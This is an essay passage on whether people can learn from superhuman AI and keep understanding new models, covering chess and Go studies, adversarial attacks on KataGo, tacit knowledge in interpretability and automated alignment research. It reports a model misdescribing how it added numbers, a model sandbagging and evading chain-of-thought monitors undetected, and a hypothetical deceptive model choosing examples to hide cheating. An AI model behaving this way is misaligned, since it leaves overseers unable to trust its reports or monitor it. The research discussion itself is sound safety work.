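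The players therefore became better at predicting AlphaZero, with at most a partial explanation of how they did it. The researchers didn't ask them to teach the ideas to anyone else. The players also never had to interpret AlphaZero's activations, which the researchers used only to choose the puzzles. They learned from ordinary chess moves.

### What Go players learned, and when

In Go, researchers can study many more players because records of professional games go back decades. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves played from 1950 to 2021, using a superhuman program to judge their quality. Players made better decisions after such programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became associated with better decisions.

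An earlier study tried to find out what the players had learned from. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. For each move they calculated

gap = winning chance after the program's move − winning chance after the player's move

If the program estimates the player's chance of winning at 54% after the program's choice and 51% after the player's, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was about 3.5 points.

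AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. For the next 19 months, according to Shin and colleagues, professionals could study its moves but not its evaluations. DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, and players argued about the reasons for its choices. In October 2017, the free program Leela Zero came out, and developers built study tools around it. Players could see which moves the program was evaluating, the winning chance it gave each one and the replies it predicted. They could also try a move of their own and see how much it lowered their chance of winning.

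The gap barely changed while players had only AlphaGo's moves. After Leela Zero's release, it fell clearly in the first 50 moves of a game but did not visibly shrink from move 51 to move 140. Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn more from a program's reasoning than from its actions alone.

South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group. Players in the army were mostly confined to base and had little chance to study with the new programs, and their gap did not change significantly. After Leela Zero's release, the gap shrank by 0.28 points more for players with access than for players in service. Military service itself doesn't seem to explain the difference, because players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's victory, did about as well by this measure as those who didn't.

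For the months when only AlphaGo's moves were available, the corresponding figure was 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from zero. But the margin of error included an improvement of 0.34 points, so the army comparison alone doesn't show that evaluations helped more than moves.

### What the Go records cannot separate

Besides evaluations, new tools such as Leela Zero gave players a suggested move in any position, including positions from their own lost games. AlphaGo's published games covered only the positions that arose in them. The improvement may therefore have come from having many more relevant moves to study. Players had also had more time by then to absorb AlphaGo's style. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give some players a tool that shows only moves and others the same tool with evaluations.

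The date of the change is also uncertain. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed 749,190 moves and found that move quality clearly improved, especially early in the game. According to *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, they date the improvement from the release of a free program in early 2017, several months before Leela Zero. Move quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

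Players could make better moves by memorising the program's suggestions, without understanding the game better. Choi and colleagues found that players' moves also matched those suggestions more often, which is consistent with memorisation. Shin and colleagues found the improvement in openings, which are the easiest part of the game to memorise because the same positions recur. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* includes tests against simple memorisation but leaves the cause open. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* treats copying as a plausible hypothesis. It also reports that human moves had been growing more similar to such a program's choices over 300 years of recorded games, with a steep rise since 2017.

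The way Shin and colleagues measured quality adds to the problem, because they used Leela Zero as the judge. Someone who had studied with Leela Zero could score better partly by adopting its preferences, including any mistaken ones. (The measure does reflect real skill to some extent, since winners had smaller gaps than losers.)

A different measure also makes AlphaGo look less decisive. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) calculated how strongly a move in one part of the board affects groups of stones elsewhere. They call this tension, and a high value means a player can't settle one fight without disturbing others. Tension in professional games stayed roughly the same from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise after 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory, and peaked between 2016 and 2019.

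Cerioli and colleagues link the early rise to older Go programs that appeared around 2006. Those programs were much weaker than the professionals, so other changes in how people trained or competed may explain the rise as well. The later surge fits AlphaGo's influence better. But professionals' error rates still climb as fights accumulate in the middle of the game, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. People may have learned to enter complicated positions without learning to handle them as a program does.

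### Giving a concept a word

Chess and Go players can learn from examples because they use the same board as the machine and know which moves are legal. Schut and colleagues expect that other subjects may require new language. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues follow up their argument for a new vocabulary by adding a word to a language model and then asking the model what the word means.

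The researchers first collect answers that show a concept, such as flattery. They then add a new token to the vocabulary and put it in the instructions, as in "Give me a ___ answer." Training changes only the new token's embedding *e*, the list of numbers that represents it, and leaves the rest of the model as it was. In its simplest form, the aim is to find the *e* that maximises

average of log *p*(example answer | question containing the new word)

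In one case, the example answers were all incorrect. The researchers started the new word from the embedding of "single", which is unrelated to mistakes. After training, they asked the model open questions about the word, such as what kinds of responses it describes and how one would plan such an answer. They combined the replies to several questions, because not every question produced a useful reply for every word, and used Google's Gemini to summarise them. The model's description made clear that the word stood for incorrect answers, although the training had included only examples, not a definition.

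A plausible definition could still be a confabulation, so the researchers replace the word with its definition in the prompt and check whether the model still behaves the same way. Suppose a model answers 5 of 100 questions wrongly in normal use, 90 when the prompt contains the new word, and 80 when it contains the definition. The definition reproduces (80 − 5)/(90 − 5) ≈ 88% of the word's effect. If it produced only 10 wrong answers, it would reproduce about 6%, so it would be missing most of the word's meaning.

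New words can also be combined. The researchers trained one word for short answers, one for answers with numbers and one for a more complex quality that they call "likely". Whether they targeted one, two or all three qualities, the words controlled the model's answers better than examples in the prompt did, and the advantage was greatest when "likely" was one of the targets. People could therefore use such words to control a model even when they find the concept hard to define.

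The definition test doesn't show whether people can learn from a model, because it only measures whether the model can use the definition. People saw no connection between the new words and some of the synonyms that models gave for them, yet those synonyms produced the same behaviour in machines. A synonym like this passes the test without teaching a person anything. A test of human understanding would give people the definition and ask them to pick out the answers that fit it.

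The researchers also chose the concepts themselves, and most are familiar, such as flattery, length and wrong answers. Familiar concepts are useful for checking the method, since anyone can recognise a correct definition of "wrong". To teach people something new, researchers would have to start from a pattern that only the model uses, collect examples of it, and train a word on those examples. The chess study started from such patterns and collected examples but didn't train a word, while the neologism work trains words for concepts that people already have. No published study seems to have combined the two and then tested whether people learned the new concept.

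### A teacher that answers questions

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's lines but couldn't ask about them. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against the program and see its replies. In the bishop puzzle, a player could retreat the bishop at once, try the queen sacrifice and see it fail. Repeating the line with the pawn advanced would show that the result depends on the pawn. Go professionals can already do this with their study tools, so their improvement is some evidence for interactive learning, though researchers can't separate the effect of interaction from the tools' other advantages.

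In 2025, Been Kim, who worked on both the chess study and the vocabulary argument, proposed with other researchers that language models should teach people about the models themselves through conversation. The model would work out what a person already understands and choose its explanations accordingly. The researchers would judge the teaching by how much the person learns. Someone learning a word like the one for incorrect answers might guess that it means "brief", see a long answer that also fits, and then ask for an answer that almost fits but doesn't.

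A model that teaches people can mislead them, even without intending to. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so when it said it had added numbers by the schoolbook method, which it hadn't used. Conversation may make such errors harder to notice, because a model that adapts to a learner can pick up which explanations that person finds convincing. A deceptive model could also choose examples that hide its behaviour. If it cheats only on impossible programming tasks, it could teach with solvable ones, and the learner would predict its behaviour perfectly until an impossible task came up. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach is better suited to cooperative models than to high-stakes checks on models that may be deceptive.

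The objection is weaker if independent testers, rather than the model, test the learner. They could choose new cases, run the model on them and score the learner's predictions. A misleading lesson should then lower the score, provided the testers think of the cases that matter. To find out whether the teaching had added anything, they would also have to score learners who had the same examples without the conversation.

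### Where the comparison with games breaks down

A chess player who doubts AlphaZero's plan can play it out and see who wins. When a language model compares two readings of a contract, there is no similar test of which is better, and experts may disagree. A learner who comes to agree with the model may have gained a new insight or only adopted its mistake. Even in games, a program's score can be wrong, since people have learned to exploit weaknesses in superhuman Go programs. Mathematics with checkable proofs and programming with good tests are more like chess, because a learner can check whether an unfamiliar idea works without trusting the model.

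AlphaZero's plans are also unusually easy to show, because its search produces sequences of legal moves that a grandmaster can easily read. The network's activations are no more readable than a language model's, but Schut and colleagues could turn each direction in them into puzzles with definite solutions. With a language model that reasons in vectors, researchers would need to find problems that share a hidden pattern and then show people what the model does with it. If people could see only the model's answers, they would have far less to study than the grandmasters had.

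The pupils in these studies were also exceptional. Schut and colleagues expected only people at the limit of human knowledge to be able to learn something beyond it, so they chose four grandmasters who rank among the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. They think other learners may need to be taught differently. In many of the subjects where people use language models, it would be hard even to identify the equivalent experts.

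## Can people keep teaching one another how these systems behave?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves got better at predicting its play, but nobody asked them to teach the skill to another player. Whether they could have taught it depends on how much of it they could put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1950s and 1960s that people know more than they can tell, and he used the term "tacit knowledge" for what they can't put into words. For example, someone can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to write instructions that would let a stranger do the same.

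### Lasers that only worked for some people

The sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge in science in the early 1970s. A Canadian defence laboratory had built a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser, and several British laboratories were trying to copy it. Journals had published the design, but Collins found nobody who had built a working one from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Talking to a go-between who knew the design but had never built the laser wasn't enough.

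Some of the missing knowledge was ordinary. One electrical lead had to be short, and builders who copied the layout of a working laser kept it short without realising that the length mattered, so they couldn't have warned anyone about it. Once somebody noticed, they could state the rule in a sentence, so people can sometimes write tacit knowledge down.

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over the laser builders because most of their equipment is software, which anyone can copy exactly. *JLence* rebuilt the J-lens from a blog post. The beginner who tried the same lens on GPT-2 also had a working version, but didn't know what to test it for and judged it mainly by how well it predicted the next token, which isn't its purpose.

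### Skills that are hard to write down

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic argue that a young field has to rely heavily on this kind of judgement. They point out that researchers don't yet agree even on whether "features" are the right units, so a precise measurement may be measuring the wrong thing. Olah and Jermyn's team once tried a new way of training the networks that find features. The summary numbers looked promising, and the team didn't discover that they were misleading until people looked at the features.

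Olah and Jermyn suggest trusting an observation when it has so much structure that neither noise nor the instrument could have produced it, as with the first drawings of cells under a microscope. They warn that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image a network supposedly relied on, can look richly structured just because the original image was. A newcomer can learn this rule quickly, but needs practice to think of every place the structure in a new picture might have come from.

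Reading a lens takes similar practice. A newcomer who sees "leverage" and "murder" in its word list may know that such lists can mislead, but still has to decide whether this one does. Researchers have turned part of that judgement into rules for natural language autoencoders, such as trusting a description's theme more than the names in it. They derived those rules by checking claims about the input, so readers still have to rely on experience to judge claims about what the model is thinking.

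Interpretability seems to have no equivalent of Collins's study, and the evidence of tacit skill is mostly indirect. For example, experienced and inexperienced people can read the same text very differently. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who described reactions to an essay in which Nick Cammarata claimed that most neurons in large models have one main meaning. The observer saw OpenAI staff from outside the field treat the essay as a historic event, while interpretability researchers said it was fine.

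Researchers use several channels to pass on what doesn't fit into a paper. Anthropic publishes small findings that its interpretability team will probably never write up as papers, and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The team's website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, has offered exercises, rough video talks and notes on the team's tools. Neel Nanda wrote *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* because the field's terms were scattered across papers that assume the reader knows them. Anyone can look up a feature of an open model on Neuronpedia, a public website, and see the passages that activate it. Learners can use it to practise labelling features, although nobody tells them when a label is wrong.

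Mentoring comes closest to what the laser builders needed. MATS, a fellowship in AI safety research, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, some 394 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort took an optional test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. The programme therefore tries to measure judgement separately.

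Companies can also pass on some of an expert's caution through system cards, the safety reports they publish with their models. Six days after publishing the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. An experienced reader would probably have assumed this, but a newcomer might not.

### How people learned to beat KataGo

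The most complete case of people learning a machine's behaviour and teaching it to others comes from Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is a free program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict the replies to its moves.

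Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting of 4,096 visits, which means roughly that KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move. Human amateurs beat the adversary easily, so it hadn't become good at Go. It won by exploiting a blind spot, getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it lost the whole group.

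Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of these games and learned to do the same without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people then used the trick against four more programs.

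Pelrine's knowledge seems to have been more general than the adversary's. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and it won 6.1% of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero. Pelrine beat Leela Zero even when it used 100,000 visits per move. The playing conditions differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that he had understood the weakness instead of memorising sequences of moves.

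People could now predict KataGo's mistake, cause it on purpose and teach others to do both, but they were less able to explain it. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, which decided whether the ring was closed. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few places at layer 26. Training KataGo against the attack changed the network in the same places. This shows roughly where the misjudgement arises, but not what the network calculates there or why that calculation fails for rings.

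People also needed a machine to find the weakness. Professionals and enthusiasts had been studying with KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, none had ever exploited the weakness.

### What happened after KataGo's developers retrained it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions with a ring. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against the retrained versions. The table combines their results with the earlier ones:

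| Version of KataGo | Method of attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Modified ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Modified ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger, longer ring | 65,536 | 56% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The attack exploited a new weakness and became less effective as KataGo searched further. Versions of the ring attack continued to work.

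Tseng and colleagues also tried two stronger defences. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned a new attack and KataGo learned to resist it. A new adversary still beat the final version in 81% of games at 512 visits, using another kind of ring. They then trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat that as well. They suspect the problem comes from training programs on games against themselves.

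The variants look almost the same to a person and are about equally easy for a person to defend against. An expert could also carry out the attacks on the retrained versions by hand. An exact sequence of moves learned in 2022 would have been useless by the following spring, but it was still true in 2024 that these programs misjudge ring-shaped groups, and someone who had learned this needed only to find out which rings now worked.

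Go is a favourable case because players can use the score to check whether a lesson was right. The weakness is also visible on the board, so Pelrine never had to read the system's activations.

### Findings that expire

Language models change more between versions than KataGo did, and a new one often replaces the last within months. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gave people who monitor models a reassuring rule: a model that struggles to control how it writes its reasoning will probably also struggle to disguise that reasoning from a monitor. The researchers asked 13 models to solve problems while following an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The models obeyed between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and they often noted in the chain of thought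 that they were failing but didn't correct it.

The researchers warned that they didn't know why control was so poor or whether this would last. By September, the rule was no longer safe to rely on. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests, according to the system card that Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

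The test itself remained useful. OpenAI had publicly released the test's more than 13,000 tasks and promised to report results for future models. A person who had learned in March how to run the test, rather than only the rule, could find out when the rule stopped holding.

Much of what people know about activations is similarly short-lived. A sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder is trained for one model, and often for one layer, so researchers have to train a new one for the next model. Labels that people wrote for a sparse autoencoder's features don't carry over automatically, because the new one has different features in a different order. Patterns can also disappear. In a CODI model built on GPT-2, steps that hold results clearly alternated with steps that don't, but this pattern broke down in a CODI model built on Llama.

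Researchers have also changed their views about which methods are worth learning. Astral Codex Ten describes how researchers were excited in 2023 about splitting activations into features, but confused by 2024 and 2025, when strategies that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited a case in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. Someone who had spent 2023 learning to label features would have had to learn different methods two years later. If a newcomer needs a year to become competent and facts about a model last six months, the facts they learn first will be out of date before they finish training.

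### What people outside the companies cannot see

People who want to learn to read a model need access to it, just as laser builders needed access to a working laser. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw chains of thought from users since it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki says the main purpose was to avoid pressure to train the reasoning to look acceptable, which could teach a model to hide things. A secondary purpose was to stop rivals from training their own models on the reasoning.

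If he is right, the secrecy helps keep the reasoning honest enough to be worth reading. But it also means few people outside the company can get the practice needed to notice, for example, when a familiar word has taken on a new meaning.

People outside the AI companies may have no access to the strongest models. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes a newer model that Anthropic uses internally. When the testing organisation METR estimated how much that model was speeding up Anthropic's research, it had been given an early version of the preceding model to test. Outsiders can practise on open models, whose activations anyone can inspect, but what they learn may not apply to the models that matter most. The selective role of the J-space in Claude, for example, didn't show up in the smaller open models that *JLence* covered.

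### When AI agents do the research

Even people with full access may get less practice if AI agents do more of the experiments. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported on agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and making up facts. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour and used the score to choose the next attempt. For each test, the score was

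share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model resisted 40% of attempts to trick it before training and 70% afterwards, it closed half the gap to 100%, since (70 − 40)/(100 − 40) = 0.5. The agents had to improve the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five tests. That mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so the agents could not score well by improving on one test and neglecting another.

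The best methods reduced all ten behaviours and also worked on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair contest. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. But another experiment suggests that the agents needed little help, since they did about as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a researcher's idea.

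The agents produced more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and the reasons for it before it trained anything. A separate AI monitor rejected the paper if it differed from the code in an important way or left out a detail needed to repeat the work. Because the agent couldn't change the paper later, it couldn't invent a reason to fit the result. A person can learn from these papers what an agent tried and why, which is more than people usually get from a model's activations. But a newcomer can't learn from them which of 150 methods deserves a closer look.

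Current models are also poor at making that choice. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt confident and one proposal scored at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would do at least that well about once in 25 attempts, so even the best score is weak evidence of any skill. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

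Experts can share a mistake, so agreeing with them doesn't guarantee being right. But a comparison with published research supports the same conclusion. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI judged that the AI proposals fell furthest short of the human papers in their likelihood of success.

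The human ratings in TASTE give more evidence about whether people can pass this judgement on. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they talked to each other. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues set aside the less confident ratings. Because the 68% reflects both steps, the whole gain can't be credited to discussion. Some disagreements turned out to be misreadings, and others were real differences about how well a technique would work. When experts discuss such disagreements in front of a newcomer, they show what they look for in a proposal, which the newcomer couldn't learn from their scores alone.

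Some of these occasions are already disappearing. Fortune (2026) reports that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours, where researchers brought their problems to colleagues, because agents now handle much of that work. OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It also says that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. The people who intervene today mostly learned to do this work before agents did it. Their successors may get answers faster but have fewer chances to watch an experienced colleague realise that they were asking the wrong question.

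### What carries over from one model to the next

Some knowledge does carry over from one model to another. The ring weakness appeared in several Go programs and in two types of neural network. The J-lens formula works on Claude, Qwen and Gemma, although researchers have to recalculate its numbers and find the readable layers for each model. Ablation, patching and steering work on any model whose activations a researcher can change. The training methods in Chen and colleagues' study also kept their benefits on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had worked on, though even the larger models were small by current standards.

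Explanations of mechanisms carry over less completely. People first understood the induction head in a two-layer model, and they can still recognise the same kind of copying in larger models, but more parts are involved. Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata as saying that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata's evidence is preliminary, but if the claim holds up, practice on one model's neurons would prepare a person for the next model, even though every label would be new.

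Lessons about how to avoid being fooled may be the ones that transfer best to new models. Researchers found readable results even in a version of Coconut that passed nothing forward. The small models they studied will soon be forgotten, but anyone can apply the lesson to future models by comparing a reading with one from a control model.

Pachocki says the core challenge of automating AI research is to do it "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". He hopes to train monitors that can read a model's internal states as well as its chain of thought, and wants companies to slow down when they lack confidence in their monitoring. He doesn't explain how people would keep enough skill to tell whether the monitors are right. A slower pace would at least give people more time to learn how each model behaves before the next one arrives.

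Developers could also test whether the skill is being passed on. Collins could easily tell whether a laboratory had learned to build the laser by whether its laser worked. For interpretability, a teacher could train a learner on one model, then give the learner a different model with a hidden behaviour that neither of them has seen, and check whether the learner can find it without help.
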